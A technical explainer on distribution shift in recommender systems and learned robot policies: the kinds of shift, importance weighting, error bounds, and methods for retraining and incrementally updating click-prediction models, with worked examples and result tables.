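# Distribution shift in recommender systems and robotics: how it causes failure, how it is detected, and how systems adapt

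## What distribution shift is and why it lowers performance

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit a collection of recorded examples, so its performance on other examples depends on how closely they resemble that collection. Engineers usually test a model by counting its errors on examples held back from the same collection. This test doesn't measure how the model performs on data that differ from the collection, so errors caused by the shift appear only once the model is in use.

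Distribution shift constantly affects recommender systems and learned robot policies. Recommender systems choose which products, posts or videos a site shows each user. Learned robot policies turn readings from a robot's cameras and joint sensors into movements.

### From click log to ranked list

A recommender starts from a log. Each time a site shows an item to a user (an impression), it records features of the user, the item and the circumstances, together with what the user did next. In the simplest case the record is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ holds the features and $y$ is 1 for a click and 0 for none. The model computes a score $\hat{y}$ from $x$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss over the log $\mathcal{D}$, given here as in *MSN* (2026), a paper on enlarging recommendation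 models:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \Big( y\log\sigma(\hat{y}) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat{y})\big) \Big)$$

The loss is close to zero when the predicted click probability is near 1 for a clicked item or near 0 for an unclicked one, and large when the prediction is near the wrong extreme. The average loss is lowest when the predictions match the click frequencies in the log, so the output estimates the click-through rate (CTR), the share of shown items that users click.

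Matrix factorization, one of many ways to compute the score, became dominant during the Netflix Prize (2006–2010). It gives each user a vector $p_u$ and each item a vector $q_i$, typically of 20 to 100 numbers, and takes the inner product $p_u^\top q_i$. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the present standard as an extension of this idea, in which one neural network computes the user's vector, another computes the item's, and a fast search finds the items whose vectors are closest to the user's.

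Scoring is one of several steps in a recommender system. The "similar items" box of the online shop in *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) first retrieves products that visitors tend to look at in the same sessions, then filters out unsuitable ones. A model scores the rest by the probability of a click, an addition to the cart or an order, depending on the shop's chosen objective, and the box shows up to 16 products in order of score. LinkedIn's feed, which serves 1.2 billion members, works similarly but uses more kinds of reaction. Its model predicts separate probabilities for actions such as a like, a comment or a long look at a post, and ranks the candidates by a weighted combination of them (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, 2026). LinkedIn first trained its established ranking model on three weeks of impressions,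 then updated it every day with new ones. The live-stream advertising system in *TAGR* (2026), from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, trains continuously on the incoming log and periodically copies the new parameters to the servers that answer requests.

Engineers often compare ranking models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two clicked posts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three unclicked posts scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The clicked post scores higher in five of the six pairs of a clicked and an unclicked post, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Small differences in ROC-AUC can matter. Most of the design changes that Hertel and colleagues tested moved it by a few tenths of a percent.

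### From demonstrations to rollouts

A policy is the function that maps a robot's observations to its actions. The most direct way to make one is to copy people. An operator steers the robot's arm through a task, such as putting a mug on a shelf, dozens or hundreds of times, while a computer records each camera image and set of joint angles along with the operator's command at that moment. Engineers then train a network to predict the commands from these observations, much as they train a recommender to predict clicks, using a loss such as the squared distance between the predicted and recorded commands. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which engineers make by taking a network pretrained on images and text and training it further on demonstrations until it can turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot actions. Engineers also commonly train policies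 in a simulator, where a policy attempts the task a very large number of times and an algorithm reinforces the actions that earned reward. They then transfer the trained policy to a physical robot.

In use, the policy runs in a loop. It receives a camera image and outputs a movement, the arm moves, and the camera captures the next image. A rollout is one attempt, ending in success, failure or a time limit, and the usual measure of quality is the share of rollouts that succeed. Robots in service provide less feedback than recommenders. A site can record soon after most impressions whether the user clicked, but a robot has no operator beside it to record what the right command would have been.

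### Covariate, label and concept shift

Call the input $x$ and the correct output $y$. For a recommender, $y$ is the user's actual reaction; for a robot policy, it is the command that a skilled operator would give. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outputs in training, $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, and in deployment, $P_{\text{dep}}(x,y)$. Each joint distribution is the product of $P(x)$, how often each input occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of each output given the input, so the difference can be in either factor or both.

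Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, give the example of a news service that picks property articles for someone looking for an apartment. A new editor changes the writing style, but articles on ordinary homes are as relevant to this reader as before. For a robot, covariate shift occurs when mugs start to arrive mostly at the left edge of the table, where there were few in the demonstrations, but the right way to grasp a mug in a given place stays the same.

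Under label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. In the news example, a crisis leads to more articles on ordinary homes and fewer on holiday homes, each kind written as before, so the share of relevant articles rises. A parcel-sorting robot faces label shift in December if the share of parcels that belong in the "fragile" bin rises from 5% to 20% and fragile parcels look the same as before. A plain brown box is then more likely to hold glass, so the robot's best guess should change when a picture doesn't make the contents clear. Label shift therefore generally also changes $P(y\mid x)$, unless the input fully determines the output.

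Engineers sometimes produce a label shift on purpose. LinkedIn's training data keep every impression with a click but only a random tenth of those without, according to Hertel and colleagues. If users click on 2% of posts, 1,000 impressions include 20 with a click and 980 without. The training set keeps the 20 and about 98 of the others, so its click rate is 20/118, or 17%. A model trained on such data predicts click probabilities that are far too high in use. Multiplying the predicted odds by 0.1 corrects this, turning a prediction of 50% (odds of 1) into one of about 9% (odds of 0.1). ROC-AUC does not reveal the problem because it depends only on how the scores of clicked items compare with those of unclicked items, and the sampling does not change the distribution of either set of scores.

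Concept shift is a change in the correct output for a given input. In the news example, the reader buys an apartment and begins to plan a holiday. Articles on holiday homes become relevant and the others do not, though the stream of articles is the same. In robotics, concept shift occurs when a technician fits a longer gripper that the camera can't see. The image is identical, but the old command now drives the fingers into the table. In both cases, $x$ lacks the fact that changed the correct output. If the site had recorded the purchase, or the policy had received the gripper's length as an input, the same events would have counted as covariate shift, so the classification depends partly on what a system measures.

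Some shifts come from the software, even when the world has not changed. LinkedIn's newer model takes a member's past posts and reactions as a sequence. Hertel and colleagues found that reactions within one visit are correlated. For example, a member who spends over 15 seconds on the first post is more likely to do so on the following ones. During training, the model had access to reactions from earlier in the same visit, which do not exist yet when the site ranks a feed. Shuffling the posts within each visit removed the resulting overfitting.

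Terminology varies between research communities. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for any unforeseeable change in the distribution of a data stream. Gama and colleagues also define the term broadly, as a change in the joint distribution $P(x, y)$, but they distinguish "real" drift, a change in $P(y\mid x)$, from "virtual" drift, a change in $P(x)$. A method described as detecting concept drift may therefore detect only changes in the inputs.

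### How shifts unfold over time

Drift is a distribution shift that unfolds over time, and Gama and colleagues distinguish several patterns. Sudden drift switches from one state to another at once, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, or a knock turns a robot's camera. Incremental drift passes through many states in between, as when a sensor wears out and reads a little less accurately every week, or the rubber on a gripper becomes smoother. In gradual drift, the old and new states alternate for a while before the new one takes over. For example, a reader whose interest has moved to holiday homes still sometimes returns to the earlier topic, and a warehouse that is replacing its boxes uses both kinds for some months. Recurring drift returns to an earlier state, as when old fashions come back or low sun enters a workshop every afternoon.

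How drift unfolds over time affects how useful old data are. After a sudden and lasting change in the correct outputs, all earlier data can be misleading. When drift recurs with the seasons, data from last winter may predict this winter better than data from last August. Gama and colleagues do not count a single odd reading, or outlier, as drift, and adapting to one makes a system perform worse.

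### A higher error from an unchanged model

A covariate shift can raise a model's overall error rate even if the model is no worse on any single kind of input. For example, a model might err on 10% of cases in user group A and 30% in group B. If group A makes up 90% of the training data but only half of the cases in deployment, the overall error rate rises from 12% to 20%.

$$\text{training: } 0.9\times0.10 + 0.1\times0.30 = 0.12 \qquad \text{deployment: } 0.5\times0.10 + 0.5\times0.30 = 0.20$$

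The error rises from 12% to 20% because group B, on which the model performs badly, now has more weight in the average. It does so partly because group A dominated the training loss, so mistakes on group B added little to it.

If the new proportions are known, the training data are enough to predict the 20%. Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the loss of model $f$ on one case, for instance 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The expected loss in deployment is

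$$R_{\text{dep}}(f) = \sum_x P_{\text{dep}}(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

Multiplying and dividing by $P_{\text{train}}(x)$ leaves the sum as it was:

$$R_{\text{dep}}(f) = \sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

with the weight $w(x) = P_{\text{dep}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$. This is the importance-weighting identity. In the example the weight is 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for group A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for group B. Among 1,000 training cases, the model makes 90 errors on the 900 from group A and 30 on the 100 from group B. Weighted, these count as 90 × 5/9 = 50 and 30 × 5 = 150, which makes 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

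Training can use the same weights to fit the model to the deployment mix. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed when this helps. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between $x$ and $y$, the ratio above is the best weight in the limit of large samples. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights improve its fit where the deployment inputs lie. If some setting does reproduce the relation, equal weights are best. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains that the true parameters then minimise the expected logarithmic loss at each $x$, so they minimise the average under any distribution of $x$. Large networks may come close to reproducing the relation on inputs for which data are plentiful, but they can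 still be far from it on rare ones.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, 30 errors from group B supply three quarters of the estimate. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives 360, so the 1,000 weighted cases are about as informative as 360 cases drawn from deployment. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, therefore train with softened weights $w(x)^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ ranges from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting). They choose $\lambda$ by measuring the error on held-out training data, weighted by $w(x)$.

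A simulation fitted straight lines to a curve in 1,000 data sets, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs on 2. Choosing $\lambda$ by ordinary held-back error gave a mean test error of 0.356. Choosing it by weighted held-back error reduced this to 0.077, close to the 0.069 from the best choice in hindsight. These results used the exact densities, and estimating them from data made the error slightly larger. However, densities are much easier to estimate for one input variable, as in this simulation, than for camera images or thousands of user features.

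### Where weighting fails

The identity needs $P_{\text{train}}(x)$ to be above zero wherever $P_{\text{dep}}(x)$ is. Suppose deployment consists of 40% group A, 40% group B and 20% from a group C that never occurred in training. The weights for A and B are 4/9 and 4, and the weighted training error is 0.04 + 0.12 = 16%. Group C adds 20% times an error rate that can't be estimated from the training data, so the deployment error could be anywhere from 16% to 36%. Reweighting can't narrow this range because the training data contain no group C cases to weight. The same problem arises with a newly published video that has no impressions, or an object that appeared in none of a robot's demonstrations. It is milder for inputs that are very rare in training, which do have a weight, but the weight is huge and the estimate depends on a few cases.

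Concept shift breaks the other assumption, that $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in training and deployment. Suppose the groups are again equally large in deployment, but tastes in group B have changed so that the model now errs on 60% of cases there. The true error is 0.05 + 0.30 = 35%, but the weighted estimate is still 20% because it uses old reactions from group B. The failure is harder to notice if the proportions haven't changed since training. All weights then equal 1 and the inputs look the same as in training, but the error has risen from 12% to 15%. Detecting this increase requires correct outputs collected after the change.

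### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how far the error can rise when $P(y\mid x)$ may change as well. They call the training side the source $S$ and the deployment side the target $T$, and consider yes-or-no predictions by a function $h$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of all functions that training could produce. Their result is

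$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T) + \lambda$$

The term on the left is the error in deployment and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source, which engineers can measure.

The middle term compares the input distributions $D_S$ and $D_T$. Any two functions in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs. A change in the inputs that doesn't affect how often any pair disagrees adds nothing, so this distance can be smaller than one that counts every change. A classifier can estimate it without correct outputs. In the simpler version, which uses single functions instead of pairs, one trains a classifier from $\mathcal{H}$ to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its best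 error rate on equal numbers of each is $e$, the distance is $2(1-2e)$, which is zero when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it separates the two perfectly.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one function in the class achieves. This term reflects concept shift. If the same inputs have conflicting correct outputs in the source and the target, every function does badly on at least one of them, and $\lambda$ is large even when the inputs look similar. Measuring $\lambda$ requires correct outputs from the target, which are usually missing.

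To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the function that achieves $\lambda$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on target inputs. By the definition of the distance, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most half the distance. Their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities completes the proof.

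The bound is very loose in the example of groups A and B. Consider a model that receives only the group as input and always predicts "no click", when 10% of cases in A and 30% in B end in a click. Its source error is 0.12. The best classifier for telling training cases from deployment cases labels A "training" and B "deployment". It errs on 10% of training cases and 50% of deployment cases, an average of 30%, so the distance is 0.8 and half of it is 0.4. No model that uses only the group can have a lower error than "no click" in either training or deployment, so $\lambda$ is 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32. The bound is therefore 0.12 + 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.84, while the true deployment error is 0.20.

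Estimating the distance from samples loosens the bound further. For $m'$ unlabelled examples from each side, Ben-David and colleagues add $4\sqrt{(2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta))/m'}$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Even with $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 examples, this term is 0.57. The formula is of little use as a forecast, but it is useful for separating the distance between inputs, which can be estimated from unlabelled data, from the size of $\lambda$, which cannot.

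### When outputs change later inputs

Both the identity and the bound assume that the model's outputs don't affect the deployment distribution. This is often approximately true for a spam filter over a short period. Recommenders and robots violate the assumption by design, because their outputs change their later inputs.

De Pasquale and colleagues model a recommender's users as a dynamical system, $x^u_{t+1} = f^u(x^u_t, y^r_t)$, where the next state of user $u$ depends on the current state and the recommended content $y^r_t$. The recommendations also affect which reactions are logged. Inverse propensity scoring is meant to correct this distortion by weighting each recorded reaction by one over its probability of being observed. An equation of the same form describes a robot arm, with the motor command in place of the recommendation. The arm's training demonstrations contain the situations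 that a skilled operator's movements led to. A policy that moves slightly differently reaches slightly different situations, where its errors can compound.

The deployment distribution then depends on the model, written $P_{\text{dep}}^{f}(x,y)$, so it can shift even when users, objects and lighting stay the same. Replacing the model also changes part of the data that the system will collect. For example, a new music recommender that puts unfamiliar songs at the top of the list will collect reactions to those songs, while the previous model's log contains hardly any.

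## How recommenders go out of date, and retraining on recent data

A recommender loses accuracy over time even if its recommendations have no effect on its users. Tastes change, shops add and withdraw products, demand follows the seasons, and a promotion or a news event can shift users' attention within hours. A trained model's parameters stay fixed, so its predictions change only when its inputs do. Engineers therefore retrain recommenders on recent data, often every day and sometimes continuously.

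### How changes reach the model

Some changes alter the values of features the model already uses. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (Iyer, Acharya and colleagues, 2018) studies a model for search advertisements on Microsoft's Bing whose features include click-through rates, such as the share of an advertisement's earlier impressions that led to a click. If an advertisement becomes popular and the system updates this figure, the predicted click probability rises without retraining. Such a change in feature values is covariate shift, and it does little harm while the relation between past and future clicks stays the same. A promotion can change that relation. When a one-day discount ends, the product still has a high recent click rate but is back at its ordinary price, so a model that doesn't receive the price predicts too many clicks.

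A change in taste is a concept shift if the inputs don't reflect it. Suppose someone who has watched action films for years starts to prefer romances. A model whose inputs include the last few films watched can respond the same evening. A model that stores the user's taste in a single trained vector keeps recommending action films until the next training run. An early response was to make time an explicit feature of the model. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites Koren's TimeSVD++ (2009) for this approach. TimeSVD++ extends matrix factorization so that a user's predicted ratings can depend on the date. Such a model can separate last year's tastes from this year's in its training data, but it still needs new data to follow the next change.

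A recommender's predictions for rare items can go out of date even when the items' appeal to customers has not changed. Most of a recommender's parameters are in embedding tables, which hold one vector (an embedding) for each user, item, brand or other category. Shared layers above the tables combine these vectors into a prediction. Each training example changes the shared layers and the embeddings of the categories it contains, so a rare item's embedding changes less often than the layers that use it. Suppose a product has the embedding (1, 0) and the layer above multiplies the two numbers by 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the product contributes 2 to the score. A week of training on other products changes these weights to 1 and 2. The product's embedding is still (1, 0) because it was absent from the week's data, so it now contributes only 1.

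Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction*, call this the feature staleness problem. They measured it on Avazu, a public log of clicks on mobile ads, by training a model on one period after another. ROC-AUC was lower on examples whose features had been absent for more periods. Rarity could explain part of this, since features that are often absent also have fewer training examples. But accuracy on these examples was much higher when they added old examples containing the absent features to each update, so the missed updates were at least part of the cause.

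New items have no trained embedding. *A Practical Incremental Method to Train Deep CTR Models* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a common arrangement in which all categories that occur fewer than a minimum number of times share one embedding, labelled "Others". A new app in Huawei's app store therefore starts with the same vector as every other rare app. New categories keep arriving. In a public log from the advertising company Criteo, the first block of new data increased the number of known features by 12%, and the fourteenth still increased it by 4%.

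### How quickly accuracy falls

To measure how delayed updates affect performance, the Huawei researchers trained models on a sliding window of data, 30 days for the app store and 7 for Criteo, and tested them on later days. The table gives the average ROC-AUC by the number of days a model was out of date.

| Days out of date | Huawei app store | Criteo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8543 | 0.7977 |
| 1 | 0.8532 | 0.7956 |
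| 2 | 0.8523 | 0.7946 |
| 3 | 0.8514 | 0.7939 |
| 4 | 0.8496 | 0.7932 |
| 5 | 0.8475 | 0.7925 |

Wang and colleagues reported a loss of 0.66% after five days at Huawei. This is the relative difference in AUC between their best continually updated model (0.8531) and the model that was five days old (0.8475). The absolute difference is 0.0056, so for every 10,000 pairs of a clicked and an unclicked impression, the old model ranks about 56 more in the wrong order. That is a large loss for this field, where engineers treat a change of 0.1% as significant.

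Performance fell at different rates on the two data sets, so an engineer can't take a retraining interval from another company's figures. The app store models lost about 0.001 a day for the first three days and about 0.002 on each of the next two. On Criteo, the drop was 0.0021 for the first day of delay and 0.0007 for each of the last three.

Decay at Bing looked much slower. Over three months, Iyer and colleagues compared a fixed model with one updated daily. The updated model's ROC-AUC was only about 0.1% higher. Its relative information gain, which measures how much a model's log loss improves on always predicting the average click rate, was about 0.5% higher in the middle of the period and almost 1.5% higher towards the end. Unlike ROC-AUC, this measure changes when all predicted probabilities become too high or too low together. The comparison probably understates how much worse an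 old model performs, because both versions used the same fixed decision trees to extract features and the daily updates changed only a logistic regression on top of them.

More recent evidence comes from recommenders built on language models. In *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems*, Yoo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B to generate the next item from a user's history of Amazon reviews. They used the oldest 60% of the data for initial training and divided the rest into four consecutive blocks. For musical instruments, the model without updates placed the correct item among its top five suggestions for 1.66% of users, compared with 1.81% for a model updated on each block. The figures were 1.66% and 1.75% for films and television, and 2.58% and 4.48% for books. A longer elapsed time doesn't explain why the gap was largest for books, because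 the book data covered only 2022 and 2023, while the other two sets covered 2019 to 2023.

The same study measured how far the users' histories had changed, regardless of accuracy. The researchers converted each history into a vector and trained a logistic regression to tell which of two blocks a history came from. Their drift score rescales this classifier's ROC-AUC:

$$\delta = 2\,(\text{AUC} - 0.5)$$

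The score is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 when it separates the blocks perfectly. On musical instruments, the score for later blocks compared with the first rose over time and reached 0.457 for the last block, which corresponds to an ROC-AUC of about 0.73.

Yoo and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that preferences evolve, but the mix of users and items also changed. In the last block, 1,699 of the 2,238 users and 3,365 of the 9,131 items had not appeared before. The score would rise even if no one's tastes had changed. It also can't reveal concept shift, because no comparison of inputs alone can. Statisticians use similar classifiers to test for shift, as a later section explains.

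### Retraining from scratch

The simplest remedy is to repeat the original training on newer data. Each day the engineers move the training window forward by one day, start from random parameters, train until the error on held-out data stops falling, and replace the model in service with the new one. Old data leave the window, so users' reactions from a month ago can't affect a model trained on the last two weeks.

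This wastes most of the computation, because nine of the days in a ten-day window were already in the previous run. A full run on the Huawei data took 12.7 hours on average, and the app store's logs keep growing while it runs. Wang and colleagues write that delays of one to three days are common when a company trains on a single machine. According to the table above, a model deployed three days late has already lost about 0.003 in ROC-AUC.

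### Starting from the previous model

Incremental training keeps the existing parameters and trains them further on new data only, which is called a warm start. The Huawei method, IncCTR, first counts how often each category has occurred so far. A category that passes the threshold moves out of "Others" and gets its own randomly initialized embedding, while established categories keep theirs. The model then trains on the new day's data in a single pass, with a lower learning rate for established embeddings than for new ones.

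An incremental update took less than three minutes on the app store data, about 270 times faster than full retraining. The updated model's ROC-AUC was 0.8527, against 0.8532 for a fully retrained model one day out of date. On Criteo the incremental model scored higher, 0.7982 against 0.7956. Giving new categories their own embeddings added an average of 0.08% on Criteo, and the gain exceeded 0.1% by the end of the test as new categories accumulated.

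Incremental training can also preserve useful information that full retraining discards. Iyer and colleagues compared a model updated daily with one retrained every day on the previous week's data. The updated model was better on several days, and the retrained model's performance dropped sharply twice when the distribution changed. In another test, an incremental model that had received no updates for over two months outperformed a model trained from scratch on a single week of data from about a month before the test. The incremental model had processed several months of data, so these results may reflect the amount of data more than the method. Retraining on three months of data instead of one week would make the comparison fairer, but it would take much more computation.

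### Continuous training in Monolith

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, shortened the interval further with a system that Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe in *Monolith*. Training begins with one pass through historical data. Once the model is in service, training continues on the incoming log:

1. The site writes the features of each request to one queue and the users' actions to another.
2. A program called the joiner matches them by a request key to form training examples. Someone may buy a product days after seeing it, so the joiner stores features on disk while it waits for an action.
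3. The system drops many of the examples without a positive action, as LinkedIn does, and corrects the predicted odds.
4. Training machines update one copy of the parameters from these examples.
5. At regular intervals, the system copies changed parameters to the machines that answer users' requests.

The full model occupies several terabytes, so sending all of it every minute is impractical. Monolith keeps a list of the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer and sends only those. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, the transfer is about 400 megabytes. The shared layers change more slowly, and Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is lowest. Predictions therefore combine embeddings that are minutes old with shared layers that may be a day old. The engineers noticed no clear loss from this mismatch, which suggests that the conflict described earlier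 between old embeddings and new layers takes longer than a day to become serious.

To test how much frequent transfers help, Liu and colleagues simulated them on seven days of Criteo data. They trained a model on the first five days and split the last two into equal pieces. The serving copy made predictions for each piece before the model trained on it, then received the new parameters. Without updates, the model scored an ROC-AUC of about 0.794. Updates every five hours raised this to 0.7966, which was most of the total gain. Hourly updates raised it to 0.7978, and half-hourly updates added only another 0.0002.

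In a live test on an advertising model at ByteDance, continuous training improved ROC-AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days, a much larger gain than in the simulation. The researchers report only these percentages, without the underlying scores or the age of the batch model, so it's hard to tell why the results differed.

ByteDance backs up Monolith's training parameters once a day. It had first planned more frequent backups but found that losing a little recent data barely reduced accuracy. If the parameters are spread over 1,000 machines and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one machine fails about every ten days. With 15 million daily users, each failure loses a day of feedback from about 15,000 of them.

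### Forgetting and passing trends

Recent data cover only some of the cases a model must handle. A few hours of morning traffic include few of the people who use a site at night, and data from August contain little about winter coats. Training on such data alone changes parameters the model also uses for the missing cases, so accuracy on those cases falls. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Retraining can also fit a model to a pattern that won't last. Iyer and colleagues give the example of Labor Day, a US public holiday when people search for different things than usual. A model retrained on data that include the holiday may perform worse on the following working days.

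The advertising company Taboola found that forgetting earlier learning could cancel the benefit of fresh data. *An Incremental Learning framework for Large-scale CTR Prediction* (Katsileros, Mandilaras and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's system. Each day, Taboola trains a "teacher" model from scratch on about 100 million impressions from the last 14 days, which takes 2.5 hours. Every four hours, it copies the teacher's parameters into a "student" model and trains the student for about 12 minutes on roughly 12 million fresh impressions. When the students trained on clicks alone, they earned less revenue per thousand impressions than the existing system.

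Taboola solved this with knowledge distillation, in which the student also trains to match the teacher's predictions. Let $y$ be the recorded click, and $\hat{y}_S$ and $\hat{y}_T$ the click probabilities from the student and the teacher. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(y,\hat{y}_S) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\hat{y}_T,\hat{y}_S)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy and $\gamma$ sets the teacher's weight. Suppose users click on an item in 5% of the fresh impressions and the teacher predicts 2%. If the student can choose its prediction for this item freely, the loss is lowest at $(5\% + 2\gamma\%)/(1+\gamma)$, or 3.5% for $\gamma = 1$. The teacher's term therefore protects old information but also holds back the response to a real change, however many fresh impressions support it.

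In a test of about two months, warm starts with distillation raised revenue per thousand impressions by 0.61% over the existing system, which also used distillation but trained every model from scratch. Click-through rates on new items rose too. At Huawei, updates already worked well without distillation, and adding it raised ROC-AUC only from 0.8527 to 0.8531. One possible reason is that Huawei's updates used a full day of data, which covers a wider range of users than a few hours of data would.

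Another way to limit forgetting is to penalise changes in the parameters themselves. Iyer and colleagues minimise

$$G(w) = \sum_j L(w,x_j,y_j) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

where the sum is the loss on the new batch, $w_{\text{old}}$ holds the previous parameters and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. To see its effect, take a single parameter and approximate the new loss by a parabola with curvature $s$ and its minimum at $w_{\text{new}}$. The best value is then

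$$w = \frac{s\,w_{\text{new}} + \mu\,w_{\text{old}}}{s+\mu}$$

The curvature $s$ grows with the number of new examples relevant to the parameter. With few such examples, say $s = \mu/9$, the parameter moves 10% of the way to its new optimum, and with many, say $s = 3\mu$, it moves 75% of the way. So a parameter about winter coats barely changes in August, while one about a currently popular product changes quickly. Unlike the distillation term above, this penalty has less influence as new examples accumulate.

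Stopping training early has a similar effect. Iyer and colleagues proved that $k$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ come close to minimising $G$ when $\eta\mu k = 1$, provided the gradient changes little from step to step. With ten steps, the parameter in the example moves 10.6% of the way when $s = \mu/9$, almost the same as with the penalty. When $s = 3\mu$, it moves 97%, because the gradient shrinks too rapidly for the condition to hold. On the Bing data, five to ten passes worked best. Two or three left the model too close to the old one, and 50 or more made it fit the current day better but the next day worse.

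Yoo and colleagues apply the same principle to language models. A low-rank adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product $BA$ of two much smaller matrices, so training adjusts relatively few numbers. Their method, PESO, trains one adapter through all the blocks and penalises its distance from the previous version. To measure this distance, PESO rescales each version's parameters to sum to 1 and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For small changes, this penalty behaves like the squared penalty above but weights some parameters more than others.

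The researchers tested both kinds of error on recommendations for musical instruments. "Dormant" users returned after an absence, so good recommendations for them depended on their older preferences, while new users appeared only in the recent data. The researchers scored the recommendations with NDCG@5, which gives more credit the higher the correct item ranks in the top five.

| Method | Dormant users | New users |
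|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no penalty | 0.0154 | 0.0116 |
| New adapter added to the previous one | 0.0164 | 0.0101 |
| PESO | 0.0170 | 0.0122 |

The plain adapter did worst for dormant users, and keeping a frozen copy of the previous adapter did worst for new users. PESO did best for both groups, but its overall advantage was modest. It raised the share of users with a correct suggestion in the top five from 1.81% to 1.93% for instruments and from 1.75% to 1.80% for films, and left it at 4.48% for books.

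The learning rate used for updates can matter more than the update method. The plain adapter performed worse when updated at the learning rate from the initial training than a model with no updates, probably because it overfitted the small new blocks of data. The best rates were 5% to 10% of the original, close to the size of a new block relative to the initial data.

### Replaying absent features

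FeSAIL, the method from the 2025 study of stale features, adds old examples to each update to refresh the embeddings of products missing from the new data, which none of these penalties does. It counts the consecutive periods $s_i$ for which feature $i$ has been absent and gives each absent feature a weight of $1/s_i + 1$. The weight is 2 after one period of absence and 1.25 after four. Features that disappeared recently get priority because they are more likely to return.

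FeSAIL then chooses a fixed number of old examples to cover as much total weight as possible. Finding the best set would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the example that contributes the most weight not yet covered. Once it has chosen an example with a certain brand, that brand adds no weight to later examples. This greedy procedure always achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum weight. On iPinYou, a public advertising log, the chosen examples missed about 10% of the absent features.

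Repeating the same few examples of a rare feature could cause overfitting. FeSAIL therefore penalises changes to a feature's embedding in proportion to how long the feature has been absent, up to a cap of five to ten periods. With a cap of five, a feature absent for one period receives a fifth of the penalty applied to a feature absent for five or more.

Wang and colleagues tested FeSAIL on three public data sets and a private one from a media platform. The table shows the ROC-AUC of FeSAIL, of training on new data only, and of ASMG, the strongest earlier method in the test. ASMG uses a second network to generate the parameters for the next period.

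| Data | New data only | ASMG | FeSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.7329 | 0.7502 | 0.7553 |
| iPinYou | 0.7528 | 0.7693 | 0.7788 |
| Avazu | 0.7210 | 0.7394 | 0.7420 |
| Media platform | 0.6316 | 0.6432 | 0.6503 |

The study's headline figure is an average "AUC improvement" of 1.21% over earlier methods, but this number averages the gains in ROC-AUC and log loss. The relative gain over ASMG in ROC-AUC alone ranges from 0.35% on Avazu to 1.23% on iPinYou. Adding FeSAIL's replayed examples to ASMG raised its score on Criteo to 0.7535, closing most of the gap with FeSAIL. Sampling old examples to replay and training on Avazu took 1,415 minutes per period, about half the 2,709 minutes needed to replay every old example with an absent feature.

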